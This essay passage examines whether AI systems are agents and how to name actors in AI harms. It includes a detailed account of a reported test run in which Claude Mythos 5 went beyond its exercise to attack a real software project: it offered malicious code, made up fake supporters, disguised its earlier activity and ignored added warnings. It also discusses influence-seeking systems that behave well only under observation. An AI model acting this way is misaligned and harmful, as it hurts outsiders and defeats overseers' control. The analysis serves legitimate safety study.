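Other results count against attributing stable desires to language models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The answers were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 per cent of the rest. If these rankings reflected what the models wanted, the models should work harder for outcomes they ranked near the top.

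Zhou and Ackerman therefore had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced entries that won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

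By Kenton's definition, the models failed a test of agency here, because the essays stayed the same when the researchers changed what a good essay would lead to. But when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the quality did drop, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Developers had probably trained the models to resist such causes. So a model may respond to some consequences and ignore others that it ranks highly when asked, and its stated preferences are poor evidence of what it will pursue.

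### Whose goal is it?

All these researchers began with a goal they had written down themselves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively. A score only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would accept cream cheese. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering looks the same as searching. With two mice, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, so working out what each wants means working out what each thinks the other will do. The calculations soon become unmanageable. For AI agents that deal with people and one another, predicting what others will do is the most serious of these problems.

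The questions about cheese are less damaging, because an experimenter can answer many of them by changing something else, such as replacing the cheddar with cream cheese to see whether the mouse still comes. She can never rule out every other description of the mouse's goal, but the same is true of a colleague who says he wants a promotion. The observer chooses which goal to test for but not the result, since the rock won't adapt to a wider pipe however she describes its goal.

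### "It only predicts tokens"

A more radical objection is that a language model's agency is a fiction, whatever its scores. Osmond and Jego (2026) make this case in *Mind the Gap*, which surveys eleven official and industry descriptions of AI agents. Many credit the software with reasoning, judgement or decisions. Osmond and Jego reply that a language model only predicts tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its text.

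An ordinary program prompts the model for text, reads the text as a command, and carries it out, for example by looking up an order. It then adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. On this view, nothing in the loop deliberates, and regulators who take the word "reasons" literally are focusing on an "anthropomorphic fiction". They should instead examine the developer's decisions, such as which tools the program can use and which data it can read.

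This is Leo Marx's complaint in technical language, and much of it is sound advice to regulators. If an agent reads medical files it did not need, somebody gave it access. Osmond and Jego are also right that most deployed agents do not "learn" from experience as some official guidance suggests. Their weights stay fixed, and the surrounding program pastes notes from earlier sessions into the prompt.

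But a true description of a system's parts does not settle what the whole system does. A cat can want to catch a bird even though none of its cells does. A clerk in the insurer's post room may only open envelopes, but the insurer still sets its premiums to make a profit. Dennett's, Kenton's and MacDermott's criteria all concern behaviour, and two of them concern how it changes or varies with the circumstances. The model in Arghal's grid produced only tokens, but those tokens took it to the key much more often when there was a door to open.

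Osmond and Jego call "agentic" a "behavioural property", and the definition they recommend describes a system that plans and "pursues defined goals". They therefore object mainly to the idea that the software deliberates consciously, and largely accept that its behaviour is goal-directed.

They also overstate how tightly developers control that behaviour. They write that an agent's programming and the instructions in its prompt strictly limit what it does, but elsewhere they call its intermediate steps inherently unforeseeable. Permissions set firm limits, since a program without access to the payment system cannot issue a refund. But instructions are only more text for the model to respond to, and even explicit prohibitions usually did not end the cheating in Köbis's experiments.

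"It predicts the most probable next token" also doesn't fully explain a modern model's output. It describes pre-training quite well, but after post-training the output also depends on which answers received approval. A shop owner can't predict whether the customer will get her money just by knowing that the output will consist of tokens.

### What the criteria leave out

A system could pass all these tests without being conscious, because none of them measures whether it has subjective experience. List (2021) thinks there might be a case for giving AI systems a stronger moral status if they ever became conscious, but calls this very hypothetical.

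Passing the tests for agency does not make a system morally responsible. A mouse, for example, cannot consider whether it ought to take the cheese. List tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. Until they do, goal-directed software may cause harm for which no person seems fully to blame. List would therefore permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had designed it to behave morally or someone had agreed in advance to accept liability.

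*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers the demand for moral AI too strict, because such AI is hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also doubts that agreements can do what List expects of them. If a software vendor signs one, an injured patient knows who will pay. But signing doesn't affect whether the vendor deserves the blame, which depends on what it did.

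Legal standing is a separate matter. Lawyers have discussed whether AI systems could be legal persons since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published what Kolt calls a seminal article on the question. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, which Kolt cites, describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the other party loyalty. A system's score on a grid doesn't show that it owes anyone such a duty. The law also recognises some entities that would fail every test in this section. A shell company that has no staff and has never decided anything can still own a ship and be sued over an oil spill.

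## What trained systems do, and which thing does it

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent and not a tool. He points out that a knife or a bomb cannot decide whom to kill, whereas software can process information and make decisions by itself.

Harari's sentence contains two claims. The first is that some trained systems act as agents, which researchers can test one system at a time. The second is that "AI" is an agent, which treats the mass noun as the name of something with its own aims. Readers can easily mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence of the second.

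The grids and toy blocks that researchers use to look for goals are very unlike the outside world. In July 2026, a British government body came across more striking evidence in a test meant to measure something else.

### A test that reached strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models can break into computer networks. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In each run, a model had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In ten runs, the model also acted against real people and organisations on the internet, though nobody had asked it to. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs.

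The worst run involved an open-source software project that had no connection with the exercise. A writer could describe it with the model as the subject:

*Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get into a test network. When the permitted routes failed, it settled on a software project that it thought the network relied on. It offered the project malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. When someone objected in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code.*

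The same writer could instead name the people who set the conditions:

*The AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. Its staff left the internet connected and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as Anthropic allowed them to do. By mistake, their instructions ruled out the intended solution. They did not tell the model to leave outsiders alone, and they had no system for watching the runs as they happened. They had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.*

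Both accounts are true, but the first leaves out two organisations that could have decided otherwise. Someone who read only that account might call for a better-behaved model and never ask why a test of hacking ability had an open connection to the public internet.

The second leaves out the attack. A writer who added it, but could name only AISI or Anthropic as the attacker, would have to say something false. Nobody at either organisation chose the project or wrote the messages, and AISI found out only when its security team noticed unusual traffic. The conditions do not account for the attack either, since Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. AISI adds that the mistaken instructions only partly explain what happened, because in some runs the model went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

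With the cotton picker, the rewriting test left a difference in the cost of a harvest unexplained. Here it therefore leaves unexplained a series of steps that only the model took, each after an earlier one failed. That is a good reason to make the model the subject of at least one active verb and to mean that verb literally.

Anthropic stood to benefit if people blamed the set-up, and AISI if they blamed the model, but neither took full advantage. AISI wrote that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions the internet access and the missing safeguards in its first paragraph. But Anthropic also called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). AISI (2026) explains alignment as whether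 a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits on its task.

### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it had good grounds for thinking so, it was only wrong about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for AISI by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

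A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task the surrounding software replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that called real people simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about its situation.

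After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, but the additions did not make it attack less. With all 16 in place, it carried on in every replay, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as carrying on. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. Constantin opens by reporting that the model kept attacking a real project after learning that its targets were real, but the evidence comes from these replays, in which the project was simulated.

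Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's own replays. Starting from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic rewrote the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when Anthropic edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" is involved.

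A reminder about harm thus worked in some of Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's. Timing may explain this, since the effective reminder came before the attack had begun, and Anthropic's later edits had about as little effect as AISI's. But Anthropic's early edits also put the worry into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion.

Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would change course if its action had different effects, so carrying on despite the added facts is poor evidence of agency. But those facts were about harm to a bystander, which gives a system that aims only at the hidden data no reason to change course. Such a system should still stop if its route to the data cannot work.

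Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated exercises and read the reasoning that models wrote as they worked. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack on an outsider, it had mostly reasoned that there were practical obstacles. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, had mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. This is some evidence that Mythos 5 had an aim and few scruples about reaching it, although nobody can yet verify that a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour.

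The copy of Mythos 5 that correctly said the maintainer was real and the copy that attacked were separate runs from the same summary, and nobody had asked the one that attacked. The two runs therefore don't show that Mythos 5 knew it would harm a real person and attacked anyway. When the researchers asked at successive points in the replays, the answer that the maintainer was simulated became more common as the task went on, though nothing in the evidence supported it. Whether this amounts to one agent contradicting itself depends on what we count as one agent.

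### Chimpanzees, anecdotes and tools

In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and several co-authors, who worked at AISI themselves, published *Lessons from a Chimp*. The paper criticizes research into whether AI systems "scheme", that is, secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers put great weight on striking episodes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Later work on another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that he was largely copying his trainers.

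Summerfield and his co-authors saw similar faults in the research on AI. They objected to its reliance on anecdotes, its experiments without proper controls, and its descriptions of models as having beliefs and intentions before anyone has established that they do. They also found little theory of what scheming would consist of.

The AISI investigation addresses the complaint about anecdotes well. The attack on the software project was a single episode, but Järviniemi and colleagues followed it with 225 replays for each of ten models, as well as the 100 exercises. As a control, they could vary the number of added statements while leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the original episode is better evidence than an experiment that prompts a model to misbehave.

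Järviniemi and colleagues do less well on vocabulary when they conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". Their evidence is a count of bad arguments. They listed 15 kinds that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. All of these arguments favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable models from the same company. It would be plainer to say that its mistakes all favoured continuing the task, because "motivated" adds a cause that nobody observed. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

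So the request for a theory remains unanswered. The investigation also relied on Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results.

Freire and colleagues accept that such systems can act for themselves, but they propose a more modest name, "agentic tool". It means a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives, limits and conditions of use "remain grounded in human design and use". The term does not imply human-like motives or moral responsibility. They also warn of "linguistic pareidolia", in which people see a mind in fluent sentences as they might see a face in a cloud. Anyone who reads pages of Mythos 5's reasoning is at risk of this, since it includes "Deep breath" after a setback and conclusions in capital letters.

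The proposal shows a weakness in Harari's sentence, in which agent and tool are alternatives. A sheepdog is both, because the shepherd uses it to move the flock and the dog changes course when a sheep breaks away. If the dog kills a neighbour's hens, the shepherd has to pay for them.

However, the term "agentic tool" only partly fits the July test. AISI specified the goal, but it also set limits, which Mythos 5 ignored. Calling those limits "grounded in human design" correctly describes their origin, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Mythos 5 obeyed them.

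### Counting the agents

Even if a literal verb is right, we still have to say which thing is its subject. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this problem with a story about a man whose AI agent improves his internet connection. The agent first makes seventeen copies of itself. They consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a group of small, cheap agents from a third company examines the router and the man's voice assistant joins in. We could count four agents in the house if we treat each kind of software as one, or well over twenty if we count every copy.

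One candidate is the *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces. All 43 runs of Mythos 5 used the same weights, which explain what the runs had in common. But a file does nothing until somebody runs it. The same weights can also negotiate rent for a landlord and a tenant at the same time, so if the weights were the agent, they would have to want the rent both higher and lower.

A single *running copy* avoids this difficulty because it has one task and one record of what it has done. In July, it was a running copy that went looking for the hidden data. But its boundaries are still hard to draw. Arbel and colleagues note that even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. After each summary, a copy knows its earlier work only from notes, and in July those notes already described real people as simulated.

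Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offered a third candidate in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as a *character* played by an underlying model that can play many others. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers a user's questions about it. Because it never had one particular object in mind, it may name a different object each time the user regenerates the final answer, all of them consistent with its earlier answers.

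On this account, Mythos 5 may have been playing the hacker that the exercise seemed to call for. It certainly played other characters, the invented people who vouched for its code, and hardly anyone would count those as agents who wanted the maintainer to accept the code. But the maintainer had to deal with real malicious code whichever part the model was playing. Shanahan and his co-authors likewise say that role-played deception can do real harm when a system can act on the world.

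The *software around the model* is another candidate for the thing that acts. Without it, Mythos 5 could only have written about an attack. The software carried out the model's commands and, according to Bot Mutiny, ended the worst run when the model had used up its allowance of text. Anthropic says the safeguards it uses with Fable 5, a model on general release, would have flagged the behaviour at once. The goal comes from several sources. Arbel and colleagues list training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and memories of earlier sessions, and point out that no human fully controls the mixture.

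Finally, a *fleet* of copies that follow one plan, like the eighteen in the man's house, may be easier to understand as one agent than as many.

Which thing we name as the agent can depend on our purpose, and none of the three purposes here requires naming "AI". To describe what happened in July, the best subject is the running copy together with its tools, because it had the task and took the steps. The weights matter more for forecasting the next thousand runs. A victim who wants compensation needs the name of an owner or a company instead.

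### "This model" and "AI"

The noun we use for whatever acts matters a great deal, as 100 simulated exercises show. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each exercise several times with eight models and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
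| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

"Mythos 5 often attacks outsiders in exercises like these" is a true generalisation. It is based on 500 runs, which are good evidence about the next run because every copy has the same weights. Engineers can likewise say that the brakes on a certain car model tend to fail in the wet, even on cars they have never inspected, because the cars share a design. The generalisation doesn't require every copy to do the same thing, and Mythos 5 made no such attempt in two fifths of the runs.

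"Technology" supports no such generalisation, because a locomotive and a canvas cotton sack share no mechanism that would let anyone predict what a third piece of technology will do. Leo Marx's objection to the mass noun therefore does not apply to a sentence about a named model. Such a sentence also lets the reader identify an actor behind the model. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos 5 and can retrain or withdraw it.

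"AI attacks outsiders" is too broad a claim. The eight rates average about 14 per cent, which describes none of the models. Even "Claude attacks outsiders" is too broad, because Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, are both Claude models and are at opposite ends of the range.

Even the rates for a single model need careful interpretation. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so they may behave worse when they do not suspect this. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. The title of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is a good example of how to report such results because it specifies both the system and the setting.

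A defender of the general sentence could compare it to "ticks carry disease", which is true although most ticks do not. Six of the eight models, from two rival companies, attempted a delivery at least once. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the problem is not confined to Mythos 5, and if their suspicion about training is right, several companies may be producing it in the same way. This is a reason to worry about models in general.

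But a common cause is different from a common aim. Delivery drivers at rival firms may all speed because their employers pay them by the parcel, without having a joint plan. Each copy in the exercises was working on its immediate task. For Harari's second claim to be true, all these systems would have to be trying to achieve something together.

### What would make many systems one agent

Separate systems, like separate people, can form a group agent if they have a procedure for combining their views into a single decision.

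The July test included a first step in this direction. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. This was loose cooperation, and AISI does not describe any arrangement among the agents for dividing up the work or deciding which of two conflicting findings to believe.

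To become one agent, the copies would have needed a reliable way to exchange information and an aim that belonged to the group, so that one copy would give up its own attempt if another had a better chance. They would also have needed a procedure for choosing one plan that members followed even when their own findings favored a different one. An experimenter could then test the group as Kenton and colleagues test a mouse, by changing what the plan would lead to and seeing whether the group as a whole behaved differently.

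The eighteen copies in the man's house might pass, if the original agent hands out the tasks and acts on the results. A million copies of one model in separate conversations would fail, even if they all gave the same answer to the same question, because they can do that without coordinating, just as alarm clocks set for seven all ring at seven. If the answers were wrong, they could still do a great deal of damage, but since the copies aren't coordinating, the remedy would be to correct the model.

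Arbel and colleagues propose companies through which AI systems could manage property. They expect more durable groups of systems to form if this happens. A system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. It may lose them if it shares control of them with systems that have other goals, so it has a reason to admit only those that share its own. Groups that choose their members badly would run out of resources and disappear.

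If this prediction is right, many group agents will compete for the same chips and customers, much as companies do now. Making "AI" a single agent would take far more. Systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese rivals would have to settle on one plan and keep to it even when the people paying for them wanted something else.

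## "AI takes over functions", rewritten with its actors named

The best-known accounts of a gradual loss of control do not depend on AI systems uniting into one agent. They include *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In all three, many firms, governments and individuals hand work over to many different AI systems. But the subject of their sentences is often "AI", or an abstraction such as "optimization", which exposes them to Leo Marx's charge.

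Take the sentence "AI takes over functions that people used to perform", and suppose the function is assessing insurance claims. A lab trained a model, and a vendor built claims software on it. The insurer's claims director bought the software and moved the clerks to other work. Customers who receive a rejection letter ask a chatbot whether to appeal, and most of them do what it advises. All of these people and companies could have decided otherwise. Once the account has named them, what is left to explain may be:

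- *Nothing.* The director wanted to save money and bought the software for that purpose. "AI" was a reified name for what she, the vendor and the lab did.
- *Pressure among named actors.* The director would rather have kept the clerks, but rival insurers had cut their costs and their premiums, and she was losing customers. We can name every rival, but none of them can end the competition alone.
- *Behaviour that no named actor chose.* The software has begun to reject claims from people who seem unlikely to appeal. Nobody asked it to, and nobody at the insurer has noticed.

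The original sentence fits all of these cases equally well. The same insurer can also be in two of them at once, if its software misbehaves and the director can't afford to switch it off.

### Sentences that leave nothing to explain

The clearest reification in this literature is in a summary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies ways AI could cause a catastrophe, condenses a scenario of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart. One event in its account is "AI displaces human labour", and according to the accompanying text, people gradually lose control when "AI capability leads to its widespread use".

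Capability does not lead to use by itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply only after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a model for the user. Rewritten with OpenAI and its users as the actors instead of "capability", the account is that OpenAI built the models, few people used them, and OpenAI then changed the product so that people no longer had to choose.

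Kulveit and colleagues discuss firms and states at length, so actors can disappear from an account simply because someone shortens it to fit a diagram. But they also omit the actor themselves when they write that under an AI-powered state, "human decision-making might come to be seen as an inefficiency or security risk". Some minister or agency head would have to see it that way and then sign the rule that removes officials from the process, and voters would know whom to vote out if the sentence named that person.

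They make a more serious slip when they warn that "AI systems might outcompete humans for crucial scarce resources" such as land and energy. At present, if a data centre takes electricity that households can no longer afford, a company owned by people has outbid them. Both "AI systems" and "humans" are too broad to show that the conflict is between the company's owners and everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues say that existing debate often concerns power passing to a small group of people, and they want readers to consider that it might pass to the AI systems instead. For that to happen, the systems would need to hold money and spend it on purposes their owners did not set. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some systems may one day effectively own themselves. Until then, when a sentence says that AI takes over a function, readers should ask whose money the system is spending.

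### Pressure that no firm can stop alone

Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* still holds when rewritten with its actors named. The paper warns in its abstract that "AI increasingly replaces human labor and cognition", but it explains in its chapters who would replace them with AI and why.

The argument begins with the claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Shops sell coffee because customers with wages want coffee. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens needs them to be educated and fairly cooperative, whereas one that lives on oil revenue can afford to ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI profits could have the same effect as oil. With named actors, their scenario might read:

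*AI labs train models that can do more and more kinds of work. Managers buy them because their competitors have lower costs, and investors favour the firms that grow fastest. Employers stop training people for jobs that software may soon do. Ministries adopt the models to keep up with rival states. Lonely people turn to them for company. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxing AI companies, and politicians have less to lose by ignoring voters.*

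Everyone in this version has a reason for what they do, though many of them might prefer that nobody did it. A manager who insists that people check every decision may lose business to one who does not. This pressure remains after the actors are named, and Kulveit and colleagues identify it themselves. They write that the effect can come about "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their own incentives are enough. Rewriting their sentences therefore does not refute their argument and mostly restores what the abstract had compressed.

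Critch goes further and argues that it may not matter much which actors take part. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and she soon rejoins them. The person in front may change several times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade only one person.

His main example is the "Production Web". Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and soon the managers use it to automate most of their own jobs. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without anyone outside the group. The outcome is the same in Critch's two other versions, one in which engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and one in which banks automate themselves instead of losing their business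 to digital currencies.

He writes that software tools "sweep through companies in nearly every industry", which leaves out the directors who buy them, but he explains in the next sentence why they buy. He also avoids personifying the process. He declines to call it an agent because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth, and when he writes that competitive pressure does not "care" who automates first, he puts the verb in quotation marks. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains that it focuses more on roles, such as producer and consumer, and on market structure, including monopolies, unions and regulators, than on what a particular firm does.

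This shows a limit of the rewriting test. "The claims director of this insurer bought the software" is true, but it may suggest that a more stubborn director would have saved the clerks' jobs. If every insurer faces the same competition, her refusal might only have moved the work to a rival that had automated it. An accurate account has to name her and say how little she could change.

Still, legislators and governments make the rules under which firms compete. In the Production Web story, courts can't act against the companies because the test in competition law is whether consumers get cheap goods, and these consumers do. Some governments relax their regulations to attract the companies, and others follow to avoid falling behind. Legislators could change the legal test, and governments could agree not to undercut one another. A reader told only that "competitive pressures" excluded people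 from control could easily overlook both decisions.

Competition alone does not explain the end of the story, in which the companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive. Shareholders need these resources too, so if the software did what they wanted, it is hard to see why they would let it go that far. Rivalry can explain part of this, as it explains why each fishing crew catches too much, but fishing crews can usually see the problem and ask for a quota. Critch also gives the companies "true objectives" that consist of opaque parameters from training, which their worried directors no longer understand. Part of the disaster therefore comes from systems with aims that nobody chose, even though Critch presents competition as the main cause.

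Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, his reply to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He thinks both remain technologically deterministic, although they discuss politics and culture, because they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and include only feedback loops that make things worse. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which inventors open a door and other people decide whether to walk through it. People may refuse, organise, strike or start a political conflict, and may do so early because they *expect* AI to take their jobs.

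Jedlička is right that such conflict deserves more space, and some governments have halted data centre construction after public opposition, which supports his point. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They may be too pessimistic about this. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the tobacco case also supports Jedlička to some extent.

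### Behaviour that nobody chose

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Christiano, has two parts, and only the second depends on goal-directed systems. In the first, Christiano expects machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, such as winning votes, raising profits or reducing reported crime, and to leave them further behind on the goals those numbers were supposed to represent. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and see which one works, but she cannot learn in the same way whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

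Many of his sentences here have institutions as their subjects, such as "Law enforcement will drive down complaints and increase reported sense of security." Suppose a city council ties a police force's budget to the number of complaints, and the chief buys software that answers members of the public. Complaints fall because people give up halfway through the process. If the chief asked the vendor to make complaining tedious, her decision explains the result. If she did so reluctantly because other forces with better figures were getting the money, competition for funding is also part of the explanation. If the software learned by trial and error which replies make people give up, and nobody read the replies, no named actor chose the method.

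Christiano does not specify which of these he means, and the people with complaints suffer either way. But his summary is too abstract when he writes of "the forces gradually wresting control from humans". He compares these forces to corporate lobbying, which has lobbyists and clients. The word "forces" suggests something behind them, like "the market" in the story of the closed bookshop.

In the second part, he fears that training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. In training, developers try out an enormous number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that wants influence has a reason to score well, because developers give more work and access to systems that do. So developers cannot use the score alone to distinguish it from a system that simply does what they want. If they add a test for trustworthiness, the system that wants influence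 has a reason to pass that too.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Influence-seekers might be common, because many different goals would give a system some use for influence and only one goal is the intended one. But training changes a system gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain from scheming, and later training might preserve that habit. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely, though possible, that it would nearly always appear even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

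In one of his examples, "an automated corporation may just take the money and run". We can name its founders, the lab that trained its software, and the bank that lent it money, but none of them wanted it to disappear with the funds. Even with these actors named, the rewritten sentence must still include a system with an aim of its own. If trained systems never have such aims, this part of his account is wrong, but the part about targets could still come true.

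The evidence so far supports Christiano only partly. Mythos 5 attacked a software project in July 2026 without being asked to, but the attack served the task it had been given, so it is not evidence of a lasting desire for influence. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not write better essays for the outcomes they ranked highly, which is slight evidence against his hypothesis. Christiano could fairly reply that a clean test result proves little, because an influence-seeker would behave well under observation. But that also makes his hypothesis difficult to refute by watching what models do. Researchers would need to examine how training forms a model's aims, or what happens inside the model.

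His wording also obscures what the machines do. He imagines that military leaders "might issue an order and find it is ignored", without saying who or what ignores it. This could mean that officers refuse, as they sometimes have, but his scenario requires the automated weapons or the software that passes on orders to fail to respond. A sentence with the machines as its subject would be clearer.

He also lists corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies alongside software as things that may seek influence, and says the worry applies even if the reasoning is spread across a whole economy. The comparison helps readers understand the idea, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should do, because a court can break up a company, a ministry can dismiss a bureaucrat, and training runs produce neither companies nor bureaucrats.

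### Keeping people as the subjects

Narayanan and Kapoor would rewrite nearly all of these scenarios with people as the subjects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should keep control of it as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. They don't consider AI minor, and they compare it to electricity.

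Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from discovery to social effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, which would give people many chances to intervene.

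One of their examples is a program from the health software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often because the doctor suspected sepsis. We can describe almost all of this failure by saying what people did. Epic chose the wrong data and did not catch the mistake in its tests, and hospitals installed the program.

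Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation can counter competitive pressure. Owners of garment factories, meatpacking plants and steamboats once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went worse. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on automated recommendations, the harm was hard to trace to any one company, and regulators were slow. They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission when comparing them with Christiano and with Kulveit and colleagues, who both emphasize armies and security services.

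As for behaviour that nobody chose, "AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. The paper predicts that companies will give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the paper argues, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. To limit the damage from such failures, the paper suggests audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs.

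Narayanan and Kapoor develop this position in their later work. Their guide says that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. It also describes their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, so a writer who keeps people as the subjects of sentences is partly urging them to stay in charge. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they co-wrote proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. To measure reliability, even Narayanan and Kapoor have to describe what the software does, because a count of its failures won't mention its maker or its user.

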